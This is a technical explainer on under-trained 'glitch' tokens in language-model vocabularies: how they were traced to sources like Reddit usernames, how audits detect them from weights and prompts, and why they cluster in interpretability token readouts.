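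Token readouts rank by dot product, which changes the result in the example. The under-trained token scores 0, and " river" and " violin" each come first for the vector they partly match. A model also uses dot products to predict text, turning them into probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that distances bunching together does not affect this comparison unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. The five models they tested still had tokens that were among the top ten predictions in a very large number of contexts, but these were common tokens like "the", "and" and the comma, and they were often correct. On one set of texts, the model Pythia was correct 39% of the time when its first choice was such a token and 28% otherwise.

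A short input vector explains why strange tokens appear in nearest-neighbour lists, but not why they appear in a true token readout. That readout depends on output vectors, which training changes even for tokens that never occur. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output vectors. McCormick (2025) compared GPT-2's internal vectors with its vocabulary and found that the closest matches were often very common tokens or very rare ones. McCormick filtered out both groups, naming "RandomRedditor" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" as examples of the rare tokens.

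### Usernames, a shop and two games

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built the tokenizer from raw web pages and then trained the models on more carefully selected text. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* reports that readers soon traced the sources of many of the strings, which people online had begun to call glitch tokens.

A comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* links to a file containing SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida. These are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one post per number. Another comment identifies the file as part of a program that updates the forum's leaderboard. The token " davidjl" probably comes from davidjl123, who led the leaderboard with 163,477 posts. Posting that often would make a username common in a scrape of Reddit, even though hardly anyone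 uses it elsewhere.

"BuyableInstoreAndOnline" looks like a label from the software behind an online shop. The vocabulary also contains "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline", and the three have consecutive numbers, 40,240 to 40,242. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a 2024 post, explains that BPE numbers its entries in the order it creates them, so consecutive numbers suggest that the shorter strings almost never occurred outside the longest one. The shorter strings are leftovers like "safeguar", but here the longest string is rare too.

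Two other tokens come from games. " attRot" is a variable in Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game. *Glitch token catalog* reports finding "@#&" in 25 files. In 24 of them it was censored swearing and appeared at most four times per file. The other file had more than 3,000 occurrences, all in code for a Minecraft add-on called ComputerCraft, so a single document can apparently be enough to add a string to the token vocabulary.

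These histories describe the text used to build the tokenizer. Finding " attRot" as the nearest token to a direction is no reason to think the direction concerns rotation or rockets, because the model may associate the token with something else. A reader asked a later GPT-3 model for words related to each strange token. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it listed "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate", which fits ChatGPT's "distribute" but not a Pokémon. For " attRot" it produced mythology and deities.

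The same model had evidently learned something about at least one token on the list, however. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, it listed "Cryptocurrency" and "Bitcoin". When a strange string appears on a list, it is worth checking how well the model has learned the token, because the spelling alone doesn't show this.

Readers can also supply meaning that isn't there. The same person told GPT-3 that the tokens were a coded language in which something described itself, and the model wrote about a powerful being spreading its code across the universe. Given the same prompt without the tokens, the model still described "a sentient being" striving to fulfil its purpose, so the wording of the prompt was enough to produce this kind of answer.

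### One tokenizer, different models

Distance from the centroid turned out to be an unreliable way to find strange tokens, even within the GPT-2 family. In GPT-2 XL, the average token is 1.84 from the centroid. The closest are common tokens such as "'re" and " It", at about 1.1, and the strange ones are among the farthest, with " RandomRedditor" at 3.33. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the two sizes might have started training from different random values. Another comment on the first post pointed to tied embeddings, which allow training on the output side to move a token's vector even if the token never appears. Tying explains how the vectors could leave the centre, but not why they did so only in GPT-2 XL, since both sizes have tied embeddings.

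In their 2024 audit, Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat its 999 most suspicious tokens. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

| Model | Confirmed, out of 999 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | no |
| GPT-2 XL | 67 | no |
| GPT-J | 200 | yes |
| Phi-2 | 103 | yes |

All four models use GPT-2's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo think GPT-J and Phi-2 have more under-trained tokens because their training text differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer. OpenAI made both the tokenizer and GPT-2, while other organizations trained GPT-J and Phi-2 on their own datasets.

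The "no" for GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because a token passes the test even if the model repeats it with a probability of only 2%, or if the audit never picked it as suspicious. Still, some informal evidence suggests that GPT-2 can handle the string. A reader who tried the prompt-generation method got GPT-2 to produce " SolidGoldMagikarp" with over 99% probability. The search inserted the token into the prompt wherever it could, so GPT-2 must have been able to copy it. When the reader penalized such repetition, the search never succeeded.

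Models that share a vocabulary also fail differently on these tokens. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes prompting several GPT-3 models with them. An instruction-following model's odd replies resembled those of its base model closely enough to identify which base model OpenAI had started with.

Whether a token is under-trained therefore depends on the model. A researcher who deletes " SolidGoldMagikarp" from GPT-2's lists because it is a known glitch token may be deleting a legitimate entry. Applying GPT-2's confirmed tokens to GPT-J will miss most of the 200.

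## Under-trained tokens across models, and why they enter a list together

A string can be well trained in one model and untrained in another, so researchers have to find the under-trained tokens again for every model. Reading through the vocabulary is impractical, since Gemma 2B's has 256,000 entries. Land and Bartolo designed their 2024 audit to automate the search. One of their measures depends on unused tokens having similar output vectors. Under-trained tokens also tend to appear on a token list in groups because of this similarity.

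### Finding the tokens from the weights

The audit begins with the tokenizer alone. Land and Bartolo set aside partial characters and "unreachable" tokens, which no input produces, because they couldn't build test prompts for either. These tokens still have output vectors, so they can appear in a readout. Cohere's Command R has more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that are unreachable and look completely untrained. An emoji on one of Command R's lists could be one of these.

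The next step ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look. For a model with untied embeddings, the measure is the length of the token's input vector *e*ᵢ:

‖*e*ᵢ‖ = √(*e*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ)

How well this works depends on how the developers applied weight decay, which shrinks the vectors of absent tokens. In the Pythia models, weight decay affects only the weights in use at each step, so the vectors of absent tokens stay short but don't approach zero. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no weight decay, and the audit needed a measure based on output vectors for that model.

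Models with tied embeddings need such a measure too, because their single matrix changes at every training step. Land and Bartolo start from tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserved for later or rows beyond the end of the vocabulary. They average the output vectors of these reference tokens and compare every other token with the average:

*r* = average of *u*ⱼ, over the reference tokens *j*

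*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *r*) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*r*‖)

*C*ᵢ is the cosine distance. It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite, so a low value suggests that the token is under-trained.

Finally, the audit prompts the model to write each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. One prompt contains a long run of identical trials in which a device echoes its input. Another imitates an assistant explaining what a phrase means, and a third just repeats the token several times. The audit confirms a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all three prompts.

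Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on every testable token of OLMo v1.7 7B to find out how much the 2% cutoff misses. Of the 49,575 tokens, 191 met the criterion, and 175 of those were among the 993 top candidates. The top-ranked 2% of the vocabulary thus contained 92% of the confirmed tokens. But OLMo could write the other 818 candidates, so a suspicious vector alone is a poor reason to discard a token.

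OLMo's developers also supplied counts of how often each token occurs in the training text. The vector measures tracked these counts across ten orders of magnitude, not just near zero. Being under-trained is therefore a matter of degree, and the 1% criterion is a cutoff on a continuous scale.

### Counts and causes

The number of confirmed tokens differs enormously between models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed as share of vocabulary |
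|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |

The counts at the bottom are probably too low. In Gemma 2B, 62% of the tested tokens met the criterion, and in Qwen1.5 32B, 83% did (2,450 of 2,966), so the search stopped while it was still finding under-trained tokens.

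Pythia has only 14 confirmed under-trained tokens, partly because its tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text, the Pile. OLMo v1.7 reuses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has 175. Since the two vocabularies are nearly identical, the most likely reason is the mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and OLMo's. Some of the largest counts come from models that adopted a large existing tokenizer. Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 both extend the tokenizer OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both inherited the under-trained token " ForCanBeConverted".

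Model size doesn't reliably predict the number of under-trained tokens. Gemma 7B has 800 confirmed under-trained tokens, a quarter as many as Gemma 2B, which has the same vocabulary. In Llama 2, the larger model has more, with 32 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 20 in the 7-billion one.

Leftover merges produce under-trained tokens even when the tokenizer's training text matches the model's. Pythia's include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav". The last two are presumably steps towards " taxpayer" and " affidavit", as "safeguar" was towards "safeguard". Such fragments are more misleading in a list than " SolidGoldMagikarp", because a reader who finds " affidav" next to "court" will complete the word and count it as evidence. That was reasonable for "phot" in Claude's readouts, since Claude does begin "photosynthesis" with that token. But if Pythia writes "affidavit" with a longer token,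 " affidav" was almost never the correct next token in training, so its output vector had little chance to acquire a legal meaning.

Careless text preparation also produces under-trained tokens. Yi 9B has the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", whose "n" probably comes from a mishandled line break. On a list, "nConsequently" looks like another surface variant of "Consequently", and a reader who merged the two would combine a trained vector with an untrained one.

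### Why unused tokens share a direction

Suppose that at some position in the training text the unembedding matrix receives the vector *h*, and the correct next token is *y*. The model gives token *i* the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ · *h*)

Training tries to reduce the loss, −log *p*ᵧ. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output vector *u*ᵢ is

(*p*ᵢ − 1) *h* if *i* is the correct token

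*p*ᵢ *h* if it is not

Training moves each vector a small step against its derivative. For a token that is never correct, only the second case ever applies, so with step size η every update is

*u*ᵢ ← *u*ᵢ − η *p*ᵢ *h*

Each update pushes the token's vector away from the current *h*. The vectors *h* differ from text to text, but if their mean is not zero, the differences tend to cancel while the common part adds up. For example, two texts with *h* = (1, 0.8) and *h* = (1, −0.8) have mean (1, 0). With η = 1 and *p*ᵢ = 0.01, the updates are (−0.01, −0.008) and (−0.01, 0.008), which sum to (−0.02, 0). After fifty such pairs, a vector that started at zero would be at (−1, 0), opposite the mean.

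In practice the updates shrink, because a vector that moves away from the typical *h* lowers its own *p*ᵢ. The relevant mean is weighted toward positions where the model gives the token more probability. Neither effect differs much between unused tokens, because they all start with small random vectors and so get nearly the same probability at every position. Their updates are therefore nearly the same. Land and Bartolo credit the observation to a 2021 paper by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu.

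Ordinary tokens get the same pushes, plus a pull towards *h* wherever they are the correct next token. The rarer a token is, the less pull it gets and the closer it stays to the unused tokens. This would explain why the measures tracked token frequency over the whole range in OLMo.

The argument holds only if the mean of *h* is nonzero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes research finding that the internal vectors of language models crowd towards one side of the space. Earlier researchers attributed this to rare and unused tokens, but the 2024 paper argues that self-attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, also causes it. The cause does not affect the argument about token lists.

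Training may also push *h* further along the mean, because the derivative of the loss with respect to *h* contains a term *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ for every token, which moves *h* away from the unused tokens' vectors. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) provides evidence that updates to rare tokens affect the rest of the model. When the researchers froze the vectors of rare tokens in a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, the model predicted frequent tokens better, and the vectors as a whole spread more evenly through the space. That model was very small, and Land and Bartolo call their own account of the training dynamics a working hypothesis.

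### What the shared direction does to a list

In an invented two-dimensional example of the effect, the mean of *h* lies along the first axis, and the under-trained token's vector points the opposite way. The two directions differ only in the sign of their first coordinate.

| Token | Output vector | Score for (−0.6, 0.8) | Score for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
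| " dog" | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Under-trained token | (−1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.60 |

The direction that points partly opposite to the mean ranks the under-trained token first, and the other direction ranks it last. If two hundred tokens had the vector (−1, 0), each would score 0.60, and neither animal would make the top ten.

Under-trained tokens seldom top the list when a model is predicting text, because the model's final vectors mostly lie on the same side as the mean, where these tokens score low. A direction taken on its own may not lie on that side, so they can score high on it. Suppose a text about animals gives *h* = (0.4, 0.8), which scores " cat" at 0.84 and the under-trained token at −0.4. To isolate what is special about this text, a researcher might subtract the mean, (1, 0). The result is (−0.6, 0.8), the direction in the table with the under-trained token on top.

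Steering vectors computed by subtracting one average activation from another have the same weakness. Most of what the two averages share cancels, and the remainder can have a positive or negative component along the mean. Reversing the subtraction would then move the whole group of under-trained tokens from one end of the ranking to the other. With the J-lens, the group's position depends on the sign of that component after the lens has mapped the vector to the end of the model.

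In a real model, a much smaller cosine with the direction that under-trained tokens share can be enough to bring them into the list together. Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given output vector. If the output vectors were equally long and evenly spread, the tenth-best of the 128,256 tokens would have a cosine of only about 0.06. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the shared direction would then rank every token along that shared direction above the rest. A meaningful direction has closer matches among ordinary tokens, so the under-trained tokens need higher scores to enter its list.

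### Cosine, centring and projection

Ranking by cosine removes the influence of a vector's length but not of its direction. For (−0.6, 0.8), " cat" and " dog" both have a cosine of 0.57 because their vectors point the same way, and the under-trained token still comes first with 0.60. Cosine can also make the problem worse. If the under-trained vector were (−0.5, 0), it would come last by score, with 0.30, but first by cosine, with 0.60.

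Another option is centring, which subtracts the average output vector from every row of the matrix. This lowers every token's score by the same amount, so it changes the list only when combined with cosine. In a real vocabulary, under-trained tokens are too few to affect the average much, so in the example we can subtract the average of " cat" and " dog", which is (0.25, 0.75). The cosines become 0.57 for " cat", 0.10 for the under-trained token and −0.57 for " dog". The under-trained token moves down the list, but " dog" is now last, even though the direction promotes it. This happens because centring keeps only a token's difference from the average. The example exaggerates the loss because it has only two ordinary tokens.

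Land and Bartolo tried two changes to their detection method: centring the vectors, and removing the first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most. In Gemma 2B, plain cosine distance led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, compared with 3,310 after centring and 2,889 after removing the component. In GPT-2 Medium, all three methods gave 49. They saw no consistent gain, but their goal was to find under-trained tokens rather than to keep them off a list.

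A more direct remedy is to remove the lean from the direction itself. If *n* is the mean of *h* scaled to length 1, the corrected direction is

*d*′ = *d* − (*d* · *n*) *n*

In the example, this turns (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), and the scores become 0.72 for " cat", 0.48 for " dog" and 0 for the under-trained token. However, the list no longer describes the original direction. If a neuron actually pushes against the mean, which would make rare tokens in general more likely, the corrected list does not show this effect.

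### How many to expect by chance

The 556 confirmed under-trained tokens are 0.43% of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary, so a list of ten tokens drawn at random would contain 0.04 of them on average. About 4% of such lists would contain at least one, one in 1,200 would contain two or more, and one in 100,000 would contain three or more. Across the lists of 10,000 dictionary features, chance would produce about eight with two or more under-trained tokens, and probably none with three.

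These figures assume that the tokens enter a list independently, but tokens with similar output vectors don't. If all 556 vectors were identical, any list that included one of these tokens would contain only these tokens from that point down. Five on one list are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five, as five spellings of "gold" would be. They suggest that the direction points partly away from the mean, but they aren't evidence that it has to do with usernames or Java code, even if the strings look like them.

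Token lists from random directions in the same model would be a better baseline than random entries, because they reflect the length and clustering of the model's output vectors. Published audits count under-trained tokens in vocabularies, but no published study seems to have measured how often these tokens appear in the readouts of neurons, dictionary features or steering vectors. The gradient argument predicts that they will appear in groups, but not how often this will spoil a list.

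A researcher could measure this by counting the confirmed tokens in the top ten of every feature in a dictionary, doing the same for random directions, and checking whether the affected features are the ones with a high cosine to the reference vector *r*.

### Newer models, looser tests

Most later work on detection looks at what models do with a token. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens and built a detector that searches for clusters of them in the embedding space. In addition to the test of asking a model to repeat a token, they asked it to spell the token and state its length.

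*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, AAAI 2026) used one repetition prompt and counted every wrong reply as a failure. It found 4,743 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2% of tokens, but the OLMo check suggests that this misses few, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in criteria. A token that the model writes with a probability of 5% fails the newer test but passes the older one.

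The count for Mistral 7B fell from 2,539 in version 0.1 to 1,020 in version 0.3. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to larger and broader training data. That is plausible, but other changes between the two releases could also have contributed.

They also give examples, but no count, for DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model with 685 billion parameters. When they asked it to repeat "Azalera", it wrote "saysay". When they asked it to spell "ispiele", it wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". "Ispiele" is the end of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples", so the model seems to have learned what the fragment means without learning its letters.

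Something similar happens in OpenAI's models. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". Finke found the Abkhaz token by studying the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, which has nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-5. About 936 rows of the gpt-oss embedding matrix are unusually short. That is 0.47% of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary (OpenAI, *gpt-oss* model card), close to Llama 3's share.

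The short vectors in the input matrix belong almost entirely to reserved control tokens and unused bytes. The strings that look like glitch tokens, such as Chinese phrases from lottery advertisements and adult websites, have some of the longest vectors. A search for short input vectors, like the one that worked for GPT-J, would miss them.

Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embedding vectors and asked several GPT models to translate each one, four times per model. The models consistently recognised some of them, so those strings must have occurred in the training text, but they translated many others wrongly. One commenter objected that vector length reflects several influences, and that the argument from weight decay assumes untied embeddings. The length of the embedding vectors also doesn't show whether these tokens share an output direction, which would put them on a list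 together.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the repetition, spelling and length tests on the whole vocabulary of each of ten models, several of them from 2026. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails to repeat | Fails at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
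| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |

The tests behind these numbers are much easier to fail, so the numbers don't mean that newer models have more under-trained tokens. Across the ten models, between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the length test. The definition has just as much effect on how many glitch tokens a list would contain by chance. Ten random entries from Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary would contain, on average, 0.9 tokens that the model can't repeat and 1.7 that fail at least one test, so a single token that fails a test is no reason to suspect a list.

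Tang and colleagues also repaired the tokens by replacing each one with an equivalent sequence of other tokens before the text reached the model. On average, 85% of them then passed all three tests. So in most cases the model could handle the string, and the problem was that one vocabulary entry as an input.

This repair won't clean up a token readout, because it changes only the input. Fan and colleagues' method adds small trained components inside later layers and also leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged. A bare direction therefore has the same token list before and after either repair.

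### Masking and what it deletes

Masking is the obvious way to deal with under-trained tokens on a list. A researcher compiles a blocklist for the model, gives every token on it a score of minus infinity and sorts as usual, so the next tokens move up. In the example, this leaves " cat" and " dog" in the right order.

Masking leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so it avoids the damage that deleting merge rules can do to normal tokens. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but made 10% of the normal tokens fail, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8, for example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure" as a single token, so the word then took three. A mask can remove "rastructure" from a list and keep the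 entry for "Infrastructure".

Blocking the 556 tokens from the strict audit would remove little of value, but blocking everything that fails one of Tang and colleagues' tests would delete a sixth of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary, including tokens whose meaning the model may have learned well. For example, "ispiele" would be a legitimate entry for a direction about examples, and the Abkhaz word might be one for a direction about people. Rare words from smaller languages are especially at risk, since they seldom appear in training data and a model may respond to them with a translation. Land and Bartolo list such translations among the reasons their own prompts can give misleading results.

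The best candidates for removal from a token list are tokens that fail the strict prompts and have output vectors close to the reference vector *r*. A spelling or length test is less relevant, because a model can predict a token correctly without knowing how many letters it has.

Even a well-chosen mask removes only the extreme cases. Suppose the example also contained a rare token with the output vector (−0.8, 0.1). The model can write this token, so it is not on the blocklist. It scores 0.56 for the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so it would rank first once the mask removed the under-trained token. Removing the lean from the direction lowers the rare token's score to 0.08, which fixes the ranking but has the drawback already described.

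A mask can also make a list look more meaningful than it is. For the direction (−1, 0.05), the under-trained token scores 1.0, " dog" −0.17 and " cat" −0.26. Masking the under-trained token leaves " dog" and " cat". Someone who sees only these tokens will think of pets, although the direction lowers the scores of both. Printing the scores and the number of masked entries beside the list would let readers catch the mistake.

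## Token lists for neurons and dictionary features, read entry by entry

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked people to look for patterns in raw token lists, with no tokens merged or masked. This was two years before Land and Bartolo audited vocabularies for under-trained tokens.

The lists came from neurons in feed-forward layers. Such a neuron has a fixed vector of output weights *v* and, at each position in a text, an activation *m*. It adds *m v* to the residual stream. If the model went straight from there to its unembedding matrix, this would multiply the probability of token *i* by

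exp(*m* (*u*ᵢ · *v*))

before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The order of the tokens depends only on *u*ᵢ · *v*, so one list serves for every text on which *m* is positive. GPT-2's activation function also allows negative values of *m*, and the neuron then lowers the tokens at the top of its list. Geva and colleagues sometimes found negative activations among the ten neurons that contributed most to a layer's output.

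### Patterns in thirty tokens

The annotators were graduate students in natural language processing. For each neuron, they looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens, marked any pattern that occurred in at least four of them, described it, and classed it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). Each neuron took 8.5 minutes on average. They covered ten randomly chosen neurons per layer in the 12-layer GPT-2 and in WikiLM, a 16-layer model that has a whole-word vocabulary and was trained on Wikipedia text. For WikiLM, they also had a class for names. As a control, they annotated lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

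| | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens, many of them fragments | 267,744 words |
| Neurons annotated | 120 | 160 |
| Listed tokens that fit a pattern | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| The same for random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |

In GPT-2, control lists computed from random vectors had over 40% as many tokens in patterns as lists computed from real neurons. Semantic patterns separate the two much better, covering 24.9% of tokens for real neurons and 4% for random vectors.

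In WikiLM, all the patterns in the random lists were names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary. A large category can easily meet the four-token rule by chance. If names were 20% of a vocabulary, thirty tokens drawn at random would include at least four names 88% of the time. For a category that makes up 2% of the vocabulary, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time. So a pattern of names in a WikiLM list is weak evidence about the neuron, while a pattern of mammals is strong evidence.

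Geva and colleagues had no rule for fragments. In their printed instructions, written for WikiLM, they tell the annotator to expect 30 English words. They mention sub-words only as one reason the task is hard, and conclude that their figures underestimate how many concepts the neurons encode. That is plausible for fragments, since nobody can assign "erning" to a concept without guessing the word. But surface variants raise the count, because four spellings of one word are enough to qualify as a concept. In one of the GPT-2 lists they print, eight of the top ten tokens are forms of "thank" or "thanks", and the other two are "apologies" and "apologise".

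Fragments may not explain GPT-2's lower score, because the two models also differ in design and training text. WikiLM's annotators also had a short dictionary or Wikipedia description beside each word to help them.

Geva and colleagues searched the raw lists for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten neurons in under five minutes. Raising the weights of those neurons reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. Their lists include the fragments "parency", "reconc" and "pless" among the readable words, so a coherent list can identify a useful neuron even when it contains some fragments. The result is little evidence about the many neurons whose lists are not coherent.

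### Weight matrices as pairs of tokens

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied the idea to all the weights of GPT-2, including attention heads, the components that move information from one position to another. One matrix *W* describes what a head writes when it attends to a given vector. With *e*ᵢ for the embedding of token *i*, the score of a pair is

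*s*(*i*, *j*) = *e*ᵢᵀ *W* *e*ⱼ

A high score means that attending to token *i* promotes token *j*. Each GPT-2 head has about 2.5 billion token pairs, and Dar and colleagues printed the top 50 for heads they chose by hand.

The formula uses the embedding matrix where exact algebra would call for its inverse. Dar and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the lists show only the highest-scoring tokens. They took 300 random vectors, kept the 1,000 highest scores for each, and compared products computed from these shortened lists with the true products between the vectors. The similarity was 0.83 with the embedding matrix and 0.10 with the exact inverse. The inverse would lose nothing if all 50,257 scores were kept.

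Some of the lists are filtered. Lists marked with one asterisk omit pairs of identical tokens, and lists marked with two asterisks include only tokens that occur in a set of movie reviews. The second filter removes rare tokens but not fragments, so "lingu", "pharmac" and "archae" remain on a list about professions and academic subjects.

The unfiltered lists include tokens that the filter was meant to catch. One head mostly pairs the parts of set phrases, such as "on" with "behalf", but its list also includes "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", the label from shop software that Rumbelow and Watkins found among their strange tokens. The token "ADRA" is on the lists of two neurons, one that promotes words about responsibility and one that promotes words about numbers and addresses. When the same odd string appears on unrelated lists, its output vector is a likelier explanation than the neurons.

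A stricter filter that kept only whole words would have deleted nearly all of the token lists in two of the best examples and hidden their patterns. A head in layer 19 pairs a consonant with the end of a word that contains it: " R" with "senal" (arsenal), " F" with "ruary" (February), " N" with "lace" (necklace). No single pair makes sense alone, but twenty of them leave little doubt about the pattern. A neuron in the last layer promotes "kish", "kat", "kowski", "kHz" and dozens of other tokens that begin with k.

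Dar and colleagues drew the neuron examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose input and output weights share at least 15% of their top 100 tokens, so the lists don't show what a typical neuron looks like.

Also in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black took directions from singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of parts that each have one input direction and one output direction. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits them with observing that these directions are often interpretable. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes the method for feed-forward layers as an alternative to training a dictionary.

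Unlike neurons, such directions have an arbitrary sign. Each part has the form σ *a* *b*ᵀ, where σ is its strength, and reversing the signs of both *a* and *b* leaves the product unchanged. The software therefore chooses the sign arbitrarily, and that choice determines which end of the ranking is called the top. Since under-trained tokens tend to gather at one end, the same direction can give a clean list on one computer and a list of usernames on another. Printing both ends of the ranking avoids this.

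### Forty entries from Neuronpedia

Most readers see token lists for dictionary features on Neuronpedia, which prints the ten tokens whose scores a feature raises most and the ten it lowers most. Two of its pages, both for Llama 3.1 8B, show how mixed the entries can be. One is the layer 24 page that prints the Korean token "디시" as "ëĶĶìĭľ". The other is for a feature from the layer 1 dictionary, near the start of the model.

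| Rank | Layer 24, promoted | Layer 24, suppressed | Layer 1, promoted | Layer 1, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "aku" 0.23 | "ëĶĶìĭľ" −0.17 | "blick" 0.17 | " tack" −0.16 |
| 2 | "iken" 0.20 | "yled" −0.15 | "ickets" 0.16 | " International" −0.15 |
| 3 | "ei" 0.19 | "tutorial" −0.15 | "readcr" 0.15 | " pis" −0.14 |
| 4 | "oku" 0.18 | "ystack" −0.14 | "å²" 0.15 | " hå" −0.14 |
| 5 | " Nich" 0.18 | "kili" −0.14 | " æ¼" 0.15 | " Pis" −0.14 |
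| 6 | "anse" 0.17 | "ighth" −0.14 | "kses" 0.14 | " paddle" −0.14 |
| 7 | " Sans" 0.17 | " Korea" −0.14 | "iales" 0.14 | "shield" −0.14 |
| 8 | "ets" 0.17 | "idla" −0.14 | "aders" 0.14 | " Satellite" −0.14 |
| 9 | " gou" 0.17 | "ivot" −0.14 | "azole" 0.14 | "richt" −0.14 |
| 10 | "sets" 0.17 | "ÑĤом" −0.14 | "áºŃp" 0.13 | " Victory" −0.14 |

Many of the fragments are easy to complete. The fragment "ystack" is presumably the end of "haystack", "ighth" of "eighth" and "yled" of "styled". The word "breadcrumb", which web developers use for a navigation trail, contains "readcr". Drug names such as fluconazole end in "azole", and "kses" is part of "wp_kses", a function in the blogging software WordPress. Others probably come from languages other than English: "iales" could end the Spanish "especiales", "kili" the Turkish "etkili" and "idla" the Czech "pravidla".

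The byte rule decodes the garbled strings. "áºŃp" is "ập", the end of Vietnamese words such as "nhập" (to enter). "å²" is the first two bytes of 64 Chinese characters, including 岛 (island) and 岩 (rock). " æ¼" is a space followed by the first two bytes of another 64, including 演 (to perform).

| List | Whole words | Fragments | Second spelling of an entry | Printed wholly or partly as bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
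| Layer 24, promoted | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 24, suppressed | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 1, promoted | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Layer 1, suppressed | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 24 | 1 | 5 |

These are two hand-picked pages with odd entries, so the totals illustrate the problem but do not estimate how common it is. Some of the sorting is also debatable. The tokens "shield" and "sets" count as whole words here, but they have no leading space, so they may be the ends of "windshield" and "datasets".

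The table has no column for under-trained tokens because nobody can recognise them by their spelling. Land and Bartolo publish a detailed report for each model they audited, where a reader can look up each entry. "Readcr" is the entry most worth checking, since it looks like a leftover merge.

### What the scores and spaces add

The scores are nearly as informative as the tokens. For dictionary features in the smallest GPT-2, the scores over the whole vocabulary typically follow a bell curve, with a few outliers at the top that are often related tokens. The most suppressed tokens, at the bottom, seldom form a recognizable group.

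Even if a direction means nothing, some of its 128,256 token scores will lie far from the mean. On a bell curve, the highest of that many values is on average about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and the tenth-highest about 3.8, a ratio of roughly 1.2. The ratios on the two suppressed lists are about the same, at 1.2 (0.17 to 0.14) and 1.1 (0.16 to 0.14). The promoted lists are somewhat steeper, at 1.4 and 1.3. This is only a rough check, because Neuronpedia rounds the scores to two decimals and output vectors of unequal length also stretch the tails. But it gives no reason to look for a theme in "yled", "tutorial" and "ystack".

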